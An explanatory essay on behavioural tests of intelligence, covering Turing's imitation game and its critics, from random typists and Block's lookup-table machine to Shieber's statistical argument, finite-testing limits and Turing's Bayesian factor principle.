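# Telling random behaviour from intelligent behaviour: behavioural tests of intelligence and their limits

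## What the question asks, and how Turing framed it

A behavioural test of intelligence judges whether something is intelligent from what it does, without examining how it works inside. School examinations and most benchmarks for artificial intelligence (AI) systems are tests of this kind. The best-known is the Turing test, or imitation game, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. All such tests face the difficulty that a sensible answer looks the same whether it comes from reasoning, memory or luck.

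In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that made the test famous, Alan Turing gives the example of an examiner questioning a poet about a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the poet replies, "It wouldn't scan." This is a good answer because "summer's" has two syllables and "spring" has one, so the change would break the metre.

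Three different machines could print that reply. One picks three words at random from a dictionary. Another looks up the question in a long list and prints the answer stored beside it. The third counts the syllables, compares them with the pattern of the line and reports the mismatch. If the dictionary holds 10,000 words, the first machine will print these words in this order about once in a trillion attempts, but we can't tell from the reply alone whether this was one of those times.

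People often run together three questions about such machines:

- Can an observer tell them apart from a finite record of what each one did?
- Could an observer with unlimited time and unlimited questions tell them apart?
- Would either kind of observation settle which of them is intelligent?

The answers can differ. Further questioning would almost certainly expose the machine that draws words by chance, probably at the next question. But it might not distinguish the machine with the list from the machine that counts syllables if the list is long enough. Philosophers still dispute whether a machine that only looks up its answers could be intelligent, so somebody could know everything a machine would ever say and still be unsure whether to call it intelligent.

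### Chance, records and capacity

A random machine draws its outputs by chance, regardless of the input, so P(output | input) = P(output), and knowing the question does not help predict the reply. Its outputs can still be coherent. A machine that draws whole sentences from a stock of remarks such as "Why do you say that?" is also random, and its replies are much more plausible than those of a machine that draws single words.

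The chance level of a test is the average score that pure guessing would earn, such as 50% on yes/no questions. Turing, who thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, gave an example with playing cards. A man with telepathic powers names the suit of a hidden card correctly 130 times out of 400, while a computer, which can only guess, gets perhaps 104. The chance level is 100, and guessed scores typically differ from it by about nine, so 104 is unremarkable. A guesser would reach 130 in fewer than one run in a thousand. A score that far above chance is good evidence that the answers depend on the cards, but it doesn't show how they do, since a man who peeked would also score well.

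A behaviour record is the finite list of inputs that a machine received and outputs that it gave. The machine's capacity is what it would do for inputs that nobody has given it. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2015), in *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence*, illustrate the difference with a student who has memorised the answers to only the questions that came up, and so has a perfect record but almost no capacity. They add that an algorithm that selects characters at random could in principle have written their article, and that a person who has chatted for an hour over a video link might discover afterwards that the other party was a recording.

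Maguire and colleagues conclude that finite questioning can never decide what a machine's capacity is, but can test for it by justifying a high degree of confidence. In their sense, a good test has no easy way to pass except mastery of the subject. Its questions are hard to predict and wide-ranging, and later answers build on earlier ones. The limit on what questioning can decide is less alarming than it sounds, because it applies to any general claim about what a thing would do in circumstances that have not yet arisen. Their account of a good test is useful because it explains why some records of answers are more convincing than others.

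Output can look random even when the process that produces it is not. Turing described a digital computer with a "random element", which has instructions to throw a die, or do something electronically equivalent, and store the result. An observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has such an element, he wrote, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of π, which follow a fixed rule, gives a similar effect. Turing had also written a small programme for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. He had made the same claim in a discussion at the University of Manchester in October 1949, where, according to notes published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, he said that it would be impossible to find the programme inside even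 quite a simple machine.

Conversely, a machine that uses chance need not behave randomly. Turing imagined a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine can start at 51 and work upwards, reaching 81 on its thirty-first attempt (8 + 1 = 9, and 9 squared is 81). It can also pick candidates at random and check each one, which takes about 150 picks on average, since 81 is the only solution. Both machines print 81, and the second does not behave randomly despite its random element, because it prints only a number that passes the check. Turing thought that random search would suit machines that learn, where many solutions exist and a systematic search may have to begin with a long stretch that contains none.

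Intelligence is also distinct from likeness to a human being. In one of Turing's sample dialogues, the witness pauses for about thirty seconds before adding 34957 and 70764 to get 105621, when the correct total is 105721. Turing didn't comment on the error, but elsewhere in the paper he expected a machine in the game to make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. Such mistakes make a machine more like a person without making it more intelligent. An intelligent machine can also fail the test because it behaves unlike a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* gives the example of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, and so fails as soon as somebody asks it what it is.

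Consciousness, which means having experiences such as pain or pleasure, is also a separate subject. Turing accepted that there was some mystery about it, but he said no one had to solve that mystery before asking whether a machine could think.

### Jefferson's sonnet

The idea that conversation could reveal a mind is much older than the computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Descartes, who argued in the *Discourse on the Method* that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it. He added that a machine might do some things as well as people or better, but its failures at other things would show that it was a machine. He thought reason works in every kind of situation, while a mechanism needs a separate arrangement for each.

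Turing's immediate opponent was Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester. On 9 June 1949 Jefferson gave a lecture in London, which the *British Medical Journal* printed as *The Mind of Mechanical Man*. In a passage Turing later quoted, Jefferson refused to agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or compose a concerto out of thoughts and emotions it felt, "and not by the chance fall of symbols". The machine would also have to know that it had written the work.

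Jefferson wanted the sonnet to be produced in the right way, and he wanted its author to have feelings. The second demand is about consciousness, but the first bears on intelligence. It is a fair demand because a sonnet is a very short record of behaviour, and a reader who admires it still has only fourteen lines as evidence of how it was produced.

Gonçalves argues in *Can machines think?* that the 1950 paper grew out of this dispute and parallel arguments with physicist Douglas Hartree and chemist Michael Polanyi. *The Times* asked Turing for a reply the day after Jefferson's lecture, and he and Jefferson met again at the Manchester discussion in October. There, another speaker remarked that choice in an animal means that one action prevails over competing ones. Turing agreed, and said that "random operation can be made to become regular" once some prevailing tendency has shown itself.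 Earlier in the meeting, he had explained purpose in a machine as the use of previous combinations plus trial and error. On this view, Jefferson's contrast between thought and the chance fall of symbols is too sharp, because a machine can generate options by chance and keep whatever works.

### Clockwork and noise

A year before Jefferson's lecture, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in an encyclopedia entry, *The Turing Test* (2024), takes him to mean that people's reactions to a machine count for as much as the machine itself in settling whether it thinks. Turing named two situations in which people are little tempted to see intelligence in a thing: when they can explain and predict its behaviour, and when "there seems to be little underlying plan". A clock is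 an example of the first, and radio static is an example of the second.

Both conditions depend on what the observer knows, a point Turing returned to in a 1952 radio broadcast. The replies of his own sixteen-figure programme would look like noise to a visitor, but to Turing, who wrote the instructions, they were routine arithmetic. Neither would have called the programme intelligent, though for opposite reasons. If intelligence lies somewhere between mechanical regularity and randomness, then where a particular machine falls can depend on who is watching.

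The 1948 report also contained a first, restricted version of the imitation game. In it, a player faces two chess opponents, a person and a program, and tries to work out which is which. Turing had tried something similar and thought the player "may find it quite difficult to tell".

### The rules of the imitation game

In the 1950 paper, Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. The game begins with three people: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C). C sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. C asks them questions, and the answers are typed so that C can't identify the players by voice. At the end, C must say which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make C answer wrongly, and B tries to help C. Turing then gave A's part to a machine and asked whether C would be wrong as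 often as before. Later in the paper he gave B's part to a man, and commentators still argue about whether the machine has to imitate a woman or simply a person.

The interrogator, C, may ask about almost anything. The witnesses can boast about their looks or strength, but C cannot demand a demonstration. Turing wanted to separate physical from intellectual abilities, and he saw no reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest.

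He forecast that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes. He did not say that this was the pass mark. As Proudfoot points out, he fixed neither the length of a game nor the number of games, and there are at least three ways of scoring it in circulation. Some commentators use the 70% figure. Others require the machine to do better than chance at passing for the human, and others again compare the interrogator's accuracy with accuracy in the man-and-woman game. The choice matters. A judge who ignores the conversation and tosses a coin will be right half the time, so 50% is the judge's own chance level, and a judge at 70% is still learning something from the answers. An inattentive judge, on the other hand, will let any machine through at the 50% rate, a random one included.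 (Whether current language models have passed, and what a pass would show, are both in dispute, as Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, reports.)

Turing's reply to Jefferson was, in effect, to keep asking questions, as examiners do in an oral examination to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In Turing's example, the witness rejects a change to a line of a sonnet because "It wouldn't scan". The examiner proposes "a winter's day", which does scan, and the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then gets the witness to agree that Mr Pickwick is a reminder of Christmas, and points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The witness answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

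Each of these replies has to fit a question that the examiner built on the reply before. For a machine that picks words by chance, the probabilities multiply. If one suitable three-word reply turns up once in a trillion attempts, four in a row turn up once in 10^48. Follow-up questions also make it hard for a simple recording to pass. Jefferson had spoken of machines that could "artificially signal" a feeling by "an easy contrivance", and Turing took this to include devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on. He doubted that Jefferson would call a machine "an easy contrivance" if its answers stayed "as satisfactory and sustained" as those of Turing's witness. He was probably right about what Jefferson would say, but that leaves open whether a machine with a far larger stock of answers would deserve the credit.

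### A slight departure from discipline

Turing described how a digital computer could use random choice to imitate a differential analyser, a machine that calculated with continuous quantities and gave slightly inexact answers. If asked for the value of π, the computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a probability of 0.55 for 3.14 and smaller probabilities for the others. The interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Although the computer chooses its answer at random, the possible values and their probabilities depend on the question.

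Near the end of the paper, in a section on learning machines, Turing wrote that most of the programmes one could put into a computer would make it do something that we cannot make sense of or that we regard as completely random. He supposed that intelligent behaviour departs from the "completely disciplined behaviour" of a machine that is merely calculating, but that the departure is "a rather slight one" and does not lead to random behaviour or pointless repetitive loops.

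The remark is suggestive, but it is a poor definition. Turing gave no way to measure the departure, so readers cannot tell from the text how slight it must be. A slight departure is also not sufficient, since a pocket calculator that got one sum in a hundred wrong at random would depart slightly from discipline without being any cleverer. The remark does set two outer limits, which differ in one respect from those of 1948. Turing described what tempts an observer to see intelligence in the report, but in the paper he described the behaviour itself and mentioned no observer.

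### Whether a fooled judge is mistaken

Readers of Turing disagree about what success in the game means, and this affects what to conclude when a random machine fools a judge. None of them can rely too heavily on a single sentence of his paper. Turing's friend and student Robin Gandy, whom Gonçalves quotes, remembered it as "propaganda" more than philosophy, and Turing giggling as he read parts of it aloud.

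The most common reading makes Turing a behaviourist, who holds that thinking is nothing more than behaving as though one thinks. Wolfe Mays, who taught at Manchester, read him this way in the early 1950s and objected. In *Can Machines Think?*, Mays wrote that if a machine announced that it had toothache, we might suppose there was a gramophone record inside. The lucky random machine is equally awkward for a behaviourist. If thinking consists in the behaviour that actually took place, then a machine that happened to print ten good replies was thinking while it printed them, which is hard to believe. The natural reply is that thinking requires the capacity to answer well, which this machine never had, because on almost any other run it would have printed rubbish. The judge was therefore wrong. This is a more reasonable behaviourism, but it means that the record of one conversation cannot settle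 whether a machine thinks.

A less popular reading treats success in the game only as evidence of intelligence. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, traces this reading to the philosopher James Moor. On this reading, a judge who meets the lucky machine has reasonable grounds for a false conclusion, which more games would correct.

Proudfoot has argued since 2013 for a third interpretation, which starts from the phrase "emotional concept". She takes intelligence to be response-dependent, meaning that human reactions help determine what counts as intelligent. Wheeler explains this by comparison with colour, since many philosophers hold that a thing is red if it looks red to a suitable viewer in suitable conditions. Likewise, on Proudfoot's account, a machine is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator who plays the unrestricted game with it in the actual world. The interrogator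 must also be fooled at least as often as in the game between the man and the woman. Passing is sufficient but not necessary for intelligence, so a machine that fails may still think.

Fooling one judge is therefore not enough on Proudfoot's account, because the criterion requires an average interrogator and a rate of error over many games. A random machine that kept fooling average judges with a very good stock of vague remarks is a harder case. It would meet the criterion, and finding dice inside it later would not show that the judges were mistaken. A defender can answer that no such machine will ever exist, since replies that ignore the question soon stand out, and that the words "in the actual world" exclude merely imaginable machines. This forecast is very likely correct, but it makes the verdict on the random machine depend on how alert ordinary judges are.

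Turing's words do not settle the choice. The 1948 report supports Proudfoot's view, because the question there is whether a plan *seems* to be missing, but the 1950 remark about a slight departure fits a view on which intelligence belongs to the behaviour. Wheeler accepts that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent but prefers a different version, the reference-fixing model. In this model, human reactions pick out a property, much as people identified water by its look and feel before anyone knew its chemistry, and investigation has to establish what the property consists in. A judge can then be wrong about a random machine, however convincing the conversation, because the machine may lack the property that the reactions normally track.

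## Thought experiments about machines that only seem intelligent

One can refute a definition of intelligence by describing a single thing that meets it but clearly isn't intelligent. The thing need not exist, because a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too. Philosophers and computer scientists have used this method against behavioural definitions since the 1950s. Their simplest example is a machine that types at random and meets the definition by luck.

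### The lucky typist

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber imagines a judge conversing with a machine that produces random keystrokes. This machine is even less likely to produce a good reply than one that picks whole words at random from a dictionary, but its chance of keeping up a sensible conversation for an hour isn't zero.

The typist is a counterexample to the view that anything that produces a sensible series of replies is intelligent. Shieber calls this view the occasional conception of intelligence and admits it is a straw man, since he knows of nobody who has held it. But people come close to it whenever they treat one impressive transcript as proof that its author was thinking.

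Requiring more transcripts doesn't solve the problem, because we can still imagine a run in which the typist passes every test. A definition that excludes the typist therefore has to mention the machine's capacity as well as its record.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block constructed a behavioural definition of intelligence, mainly to attack it. He began with the crude view that to be intelligent is to pass the Turing test. He objected that a pass "may have been accidental", and that human judges can be too strict or too gullible. His example of gullibility was ELIZA, a short program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words such as "father". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room before talking to it. Block therefore removed the judge from the definition and supposed, for the sake of argument, that a "sensible" reply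 could be defined without relying on the idea of intelligence. Intelligence, at least in conversation, would then be the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be".

Those last words exclude the typist, which would have answered almost any other remark with nonsense. The typist has some chance of producing any string of characters, and so of answering any remark sensibly, but a capacity has to be more than a bare possibility. Otherwise, Block points out, Jimmy Carter would have the capacity to bear children, because in some possible world surgeons have given him a womb.

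Block preferred the word "capacity" to "disposition" for a different reason. A paralysed person cannot reply and a clever person may choose to act stupid, yet both could reply sensibly if their circumstances or wishes changed. The new wording also avoids the standard objection to behaviourism that an actor can fake pain perfectly without feeling any. It is hard to see how anybody could fake intelligence perfectly, in answer to every possible question, without being intelligent, but Block designed his machine to show how this could be done.

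### Block's lookup table

The lookup-table machine, which later philosophers nicknamed Blockhead, uses stored replies instead of thinking. Block imagined a typed conversation lasting at most an hour. A person can press only a limited number of keys in that time, and a keyboard has a limited number of characters, so the number of different texts that anyone could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block called these texts typable strings, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

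A very large team of programmers goes through the list and keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always makes sense. The first speaker, the judge, can say anything. If the judge asks for nonsense, then nonsense counts as a sensible reply. The programmers finish recording the strings they kept on tape before the judge arrives.

Suppose the judge opens with the question about "a spring day" from Turing's example. The machine searches the tape for strings that begin with this question, picks one at random and types its second sentence, which might be "It wouldn't scan." The judge then suggests "a winter's day". The machine looks for strings that begin with these three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. It repeats the search at every turn until the hour is up. The machine picks strings at random, but it is not a random machine, because the strings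 it can choose from depend on everything the judge has typed.

Block also described a version that needs less stored text, in which the programmers write only one reply to each possible remark at each point in the conversation. The stored text then forms a tree, with a branch for everything the judge might type next. The programmers can keep the replies consistent by writing them all in the character of one person. In *The mind as the software of the brain* (1995), that person is Block's Aunt Bubbles. When the judge types "Explain general relativity", she tells the judge to ask her nephew, who is the professor. When the judge types "xyxyxyxyxyxyxy!", she replies that her nephew had warned her about weird messages.

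This machine has the capacity that the typist lacked. It has a sensible reply stored for anything the judge might type within the hour, so it is intelligent by the definition above. Block thought that it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that no behavioural capacity is sufficient for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. It implies that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, even though only one of them was intelligent.

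Psychologism is weaker than it may sound, because Block didn't require intelligent beings to think as humans do. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work on very different principles. He wrote that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". The doctrine excludes at least one kind of processing and leaves open how many other kinds would count as intelligent.

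It is less obvious exactly what is wrong with the table, but a natural answer is that its cleverness belongs to the programmers. If the machine makes a good pun, a programmer thought of it in advance. Block compared the machine to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The player's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence of the player's own ability.

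The machine's reliance on its programmers' cleverness cannot be Block's whole reason for calling it unintelligent. In a footnote, he supposed that the same machine came into existence through a cosmic accident, without any programmers. He thought it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. Chance produced all of the accidental table's good replies, as it did the lucky typist's. But the table contains replies prepared in advance for every possible remark, so it really does have the capacity to converse, whereas the typist's lucky performance is not evidence of such a capacity.

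Block could not say precisely what the machine lacked. He called it "richness" of information processing and guessed that it had something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving. He defended this vagueness by arguing that we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even if we had no better one. The comparison is fair only if the table is as clearly unintelligent as a paper clip is lifeless, which some of Block's critics deny.

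### Shannon, McCarthy and Searle

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and John McCarthy, a pioneer of AI, described such a machine before Block did. They raised the same objection to Turing in 1956, at the start of a volume called *Automata Studies*. Their machine has a response for every possible input, and it "merely looks up in a 'dictionary' the appropriate response". They thought that such a machine did not fit the ordinary concept of thinking, and that a definition of it should consider how a machine arrives at its responses. Block worked out the construction in detail and defended it against a long series of objections. In a way, the idea goes back to Descartes, since the table is the kind of mechanism he thought impossible in practice, with a separate arrangement for every situation.

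John Searle's Chinese Room, published in 1980, is a more famous argument with a different target. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an English rulebook. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules for matching and arranging symbols to send back answers that a Chinese speaker would accept. Searle argued that the person still doesn't understand Chinese, and that no computer understands anything merely by running a program, because programs also only manipulate symbols. If he is right, the machine that looks up its answer about the sonnet and the machine that counts the syllables both lack understanding. Block's argument applies only to the machine that looks up its answer, and he believed that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. Block also distinguished intelligence, the capacity to solve problems and make decisions,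 from intentionality, the property of being about something. He noted that words on a page have intentionality but no intelligence.

### Whether its behaviour would give it away

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its internal processes. If so, the example does not threaten behaviourism and, Ben-Yami thinks, even supports some version of it. He follows Wittgenstein in holding that, as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside".

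Block designed the machine so that its replies within the hour would be as good as a person's, which makes the difference in behaviour hard to find. One possible difference is that a table the programmers finished last year contains no informed answer to a question about this week's news. Block replied that someone can be intelligent without following the news, and that the programmers could model a Robinson Crusoe who had heard nothing for 25 years.

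Repetition might also reveal that a machine only seems intelligent. A machine that stores one reply to each remark will hold the same conversation with any two judges who type the same things. The computer scientist Drew McDermott therefore argues in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) that Block's example works only if the judges cannot compare notes. Comparing notes would help to catch the Aunt Bubbles version, but it would be less effective against the version that chooses at random among suitable strings, because that machine can vary its replies.

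A more serious difference is that the machine has nothing more to say once the hour is over, so a judge who kept the length of the test secret might expose it. Block answered that the programmers can prepare for a longer test, and that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. His critics can reply that death, boredom and lack of memory stop a person from talking, but the ability to use language has no such limit. Block agreed that this difference is probably real. But he said that describing it requires distinguishing a person's language ability from memory and motivation, which a behaviourist is not entitled to do because it involves theorising about internal mechanisms.

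Block's answer works against a strict behaviourist. It works less well against someone who only wants an observable sign of the difference, because a judge can notice that a machine has stopped replying without any theory of the mind. A long enough conversation will expose any given table, but no single length will expose every table, so a judge cannot be sure that a test the machine passed was long enough.

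### What the table would have to contain

McDermott suspects that people accept Block's conclusion too quickly because they haven't thought about what the table would hold. He limits each of the judge's remarks to 500 characters and mostly to the 10,000 most common words, which still leaves about 10^367 possible remarks at every turn. He estimates that the table would need about 10^17,500 entries for an hour of roughly 50 exchanges.

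Each entry in the table must also store a time for every character. If the judge asks for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 divided by 203, a person will usually take longer over the division, so a machine that printed both answers at the same speed would soon arouse suspicion.

Memory requires even more entries in a lookup table. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep", and promises to ask about it later. An ordinary program would store the name in one place and retrieve it when needed. A pure lookup table can't do this, so it needs a separate copy of the rest of the conversation for Pradeep, another for Fred, and so on for every name the judge might have given.

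People often move from the claim that an enormous table could pass the Turing test to the claim that a collection of simple tricks could pass it. Block encouraged this move when he suggested that a small table combined with some ELIZA-style tricks might do as well as a bored and inattentive person. McDermott objects that nobody has found a short list of tricks that would make much difference to a table size like 10^17,500. Even a shortcut such as storing a name in one place is a small piece of information processing, and a program with enough such shortcuts may no longer be a clear case of an unintelligent machine. Whether today's language models mostly store their answers or compute them is a question about how they work inside.

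McDermott also makes the bolder claim that the table might be intelligent. He first rules out a table written by a team of people, since it would only relay their thoughts after a delay. He then assumes that an intelligent program could exist and asks what would happen if a programmer gradually converted it into a table. For example, a programmer could take a program that adds two single-digit numbers, run it on all 100 pairs, store the answers and delete the instructions for adding. McDermott shows that a long series of automatic changes like this could turn an intelligent program that talks like Block's aunt into a table of replies. The program's behaviour stays the same throughout, and no single change seems to destroy its intelligence. He concludes that if the original program has mental states, so does the table.

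This argument is ingenious but not convincing. Many small changes can add up to a large one, as when somebody goes bald one hair at a time. It is also hard to see how anyone could work out the original program's reply to a remark without carrying out the program's own steps. If those steps amount to thinking, the thinking happened before the conversation began, and the table only relays the results. McDermott makes the same objection to a table written by people. He does show that the comparison with a toaster is too hasty. A system with 10^17,500 entries, whose every reply depends on the whole conversation so far, is so unlike any familiar machine that our intuitions about it are not very reliable.

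### Too large for the universe

The storage problem arises long before the conversation reaches an hour. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^20, or 10^80, different strings of 20 words. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so a list that used one atom for each string would use all of them. There are 10^400 strings of 100 words, and listing them in the same way would take the atoms of 10^320 universes.

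Most of these strings are meaningless, but excluding them still leaves too many. Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about five bits of information per word, which implies roughly 2^500, or 10^150, plausible strings of 100 words. That is 10^70 strings for every atom in the observable universe, for a conversation that takes half a minute at a normal speaking rate. The tree version is smaller because only the judge's words multiply the number of branches. If the judge contributes 50 of the 100 words and can use any words, there are 10^200 branches. Block suggested restricting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, but this leaves about 10^293 strings of 100 words.

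Block knew about the problem, and roughly estimated 10^1500 strings for an hour. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, then an unintelligent thing with that capacity should be impossible under any laws of physics, like a married bachelor. This is a good answer to anyone who defines intelligence as that capacity. Block also speculated in 1981 that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that the tapes could fit inside a human head. Shieber objects that, according to current physics, the surface area of a region limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides. By 1995, Block described the machine as logically but not physically possible.

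Turing probably did not offer a definition. In an introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland argues that Turing proposed only a criterion, which has to be reliable in the actual world but not in every possible one. Copeland finds a hint of Turing's likely response in the 1952 radio discussion. The mathematician Max Newman said that a machine could find the best chess move by analysing every variation, but that this would take thousands of millions of years. Turing replied that all the real technical difficulty would lie in this "time factor". On Copeland's reading, a table that nobody could store or search in a reasonable time is irrelevant to a test of real machines.

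### What a pass is evidence for

Shieber uses the size of the table to argue that passing a Turing test is strong evidence of intelligence, though not proof. He accepts that Block is right in principle, but thinks a judge can use statistics and physics together to rule out both the lucky typist and the lookup table, with a tiny chance of error.

The statistical part shows that a machine without a general capacity to converse is very unlikely to pass by luck. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. If the judge picks 100 conversations at random, the chance that the machine will respond sensibly in at least 75 of them is at most about one in 500. With 1,000 conversations and the same 75% standard, the chance is at most about one in 10^27. A machine that reaches this standard therefore almost certainly has a general capacity to converse, including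 in conversations the judge never tried.

The physical part deals with memorisation. Any computer could store replies for 1,000 particular conversations. But a table that covers half of all possible conversations roughly doubles in size with every extra character, because English carries about one bit of information per character. Shieber estimates, deliberately generously, that the universe could store 10^200 bits. The table would exceed this limit once the conversation reached about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to speak. Even if the universe could store 10^1200 bits, the table would outgrow it at about 800 words. So a machine that can handle most conversations longer than this must be doing something other than looking up complete replies.

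Block anticipated part of this argument. Daniel Dennett had suggested to him that intelligence might be the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that anyone who adds such a condition has accepted psychologism, because the condition concerns the machine's internal workings. Shieber agrees that it concerns internal workings, but replies that a judge can tell from the machine's behaviour whether it meets the condition, given some very weak assumptions about physics. Both can be right, because Block's argument is about what intelligence is and Shieber's is about how an observer could recognise it.

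Block and Shieber disagree more about whether a compact machine with the right capacity must be intelligent. Block imagined a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the movement of every particle in the person's body. It might need no more storage for a year of conversation than for an hour, but Block doubted that it would be thinking. He made a similar suggestion about a computer that works from a description of a person's psychology, but according to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that this suggestion went too far. Shieber says he has answered only Block's objection to the Turing test, and that some other objection might succeed.

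The calculation also depends on how the judge chooses questions. Shieber's figures assume that the judge picks at random from the whole range of possible conversations, but real judges do not do this. If most of them ask about the weather, the judge's job and whether the machine is human, a modest table with some vague remarks in reserve could do well. Such a table would be much less likely to succeed against the kind of questioning that Maguire and colleagues recommend.

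For the same reason, a transcript is weaker evidence for its readers than for the judge. Shieber gives the example of a "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics the programmers have prepared. The questioner knows that the demo shows nothing about the machine's general capacity. Someone who reads the transcript may be very impressed, although a table with a few dozen entries could have produced the whole conversation.

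## What a finite test can and cannot prove

Shieber's judge can make the chance of a machine passing by luck as small as she likes by asking more questions, but she can never reduce it to zero. Maguire and colleagues prove the related and broader result that no finite series of questions can establish what a machine would do with every possible input.

### The unasked question

The proof concerns a black box, a machine that an observer can question but not open. The box answers yes or no to any string of characters, and the observer wants to know whether it answers yes to exactly the strings in some set, such as the prime numbers written in digits. She can look up the correct answer to any question and choose each question based on the earlier answers. She can ask as many questions as she likes, but she must eventually stop and either accept the box as perfect or reject it.

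1. If the observer would reject every box, she is wrong about the box that always answers correctly. So suppose there is some box, g, that she accepts.
2. She asked g a finite number of questions before accepting it. If g got any of them wrong, she has accepted a faulty box and is already mistaken. So suppose g got them all right.
3. There are infinitely many strings, so there is at least one, y, that she never asked about.
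4. Now imagine a second box, f, that answers exactly as g does except at y, where it gives the wrong answer.
5. The observer puts the same first question to f and gets the same answer, which leads her to the same second question, and so on to the end. She accepts f, and she is wrong.

Every observer is therefore wrong about at least one box, however she chooses her questions. Choosing them at random doesn't help much, because among infinitely many strings there is always one that she is extremely unlikely to pick. Edward Moore proved a similar theorem in 1956, in the same volume as Shannon and McCarthy's objection to Turing. He showed that for any machine and any experiment on it, other machines would have given the same results, although some further experiment could distinguish them from the original.

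The proof is less damaging to tests than it may seem, because it counts a single mistake as failure. The box f is wrong about only one number out of infinitely many, and most people would say that it can recognise primes. We could also change step 4 so that the second box is wrong about every number the observer didn't ask about. If she always asks the same questions, she will accept this box too, even though it can't recognise primes. If she draws her questions at random from a large range, she will almost certainly catch one of its mistakes within a few questions. She will probably never catch f's mistake, but a single wrong answer among infinitely many hardly matters.

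Maguire and colleagues distinguish between deciding what a machine can do and testing for it. In their example, a signal from a distant solar system could make us very confident that somebody intelligent had sent it, but never certain. They also point out that everything other people have communicated to us is a finite string of symbols. Anyone who insists on certainty that a machine is intelligent should therefore also doubt that other people are.

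They go too far when they call the question of whether the mind is a program pointless, on the grounds that it has no demonstrable implications. Their proof applies to an observer who can only ask questions. It doesn't show that other evidence, such as an examination of the mechanism, would be irrelevant.

### Adding up the evidence

Turing had a way of measuring this kind of confidence before he wrote about the imitation game. He set it out in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking paper from the Second World War that appeared in a typeset edition in 2015. His "factor principle", a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

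odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | theory true) / P(evidence | theory false)

Statisticians now call the fraction at the end the likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Turing's example is a man who may have died of heart failure. If one man in five dies this way, the odds start at 1 to 4. Two-thirds of men who die of heart failure die in bed, compared with a quarter of other men (Turing called his facts "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate"). Learning that this man died in bed therefore multiplies the odds by 8/3, to 2 to 3. Learning that his father died of heart failure multiplies them by 2.4, and learning that his bedroom was on the ground floor multiplies them by 10. The three factors multiply to 64, so the final odds are 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

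Multiplying the factors is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each theory. Codebreakers sometimes had thousands of factors to combine, so they added logarithms instead. Their unit was the deciban, named after the town of Banbury. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and three roughly double them. The evidence about the dead man comes to 18 decibans.

The same arithmetic rules out the lucky typist. Suppose the typist presses 27 keys, for the letters and the space, at random with equal probability. The chance of typing a particular 500-character reply is 1 in 27^500, or about 10^-716.

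The corresponding figure for a competent writer depends on how predictable English is. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated this by asking people to guess a text one letter at a time. When they knew the preceding 100 letters, their first guess at the next one was right 80 times out of 100. From the number of guesses each letter took, Shannon calculated that each character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information. At one bit, a character is about as hard to predict as a coin toss, so a competent writer would produce this particular 500-character reply with a probability of about 1 in 2^500, or 10^-151.

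Both probabilities are tiny, so the reply's improbability under one hypothesis shows very little by itself. Their ratio is what matters, and the reply is about 10^565 times more probable if it came from the writer. Each character multiplies the odds by 13.5 on average, which is about 11 decibans. Using Shannon's two bounds instead of one bit per character gives a ratio between about 10^520 and 10^625.

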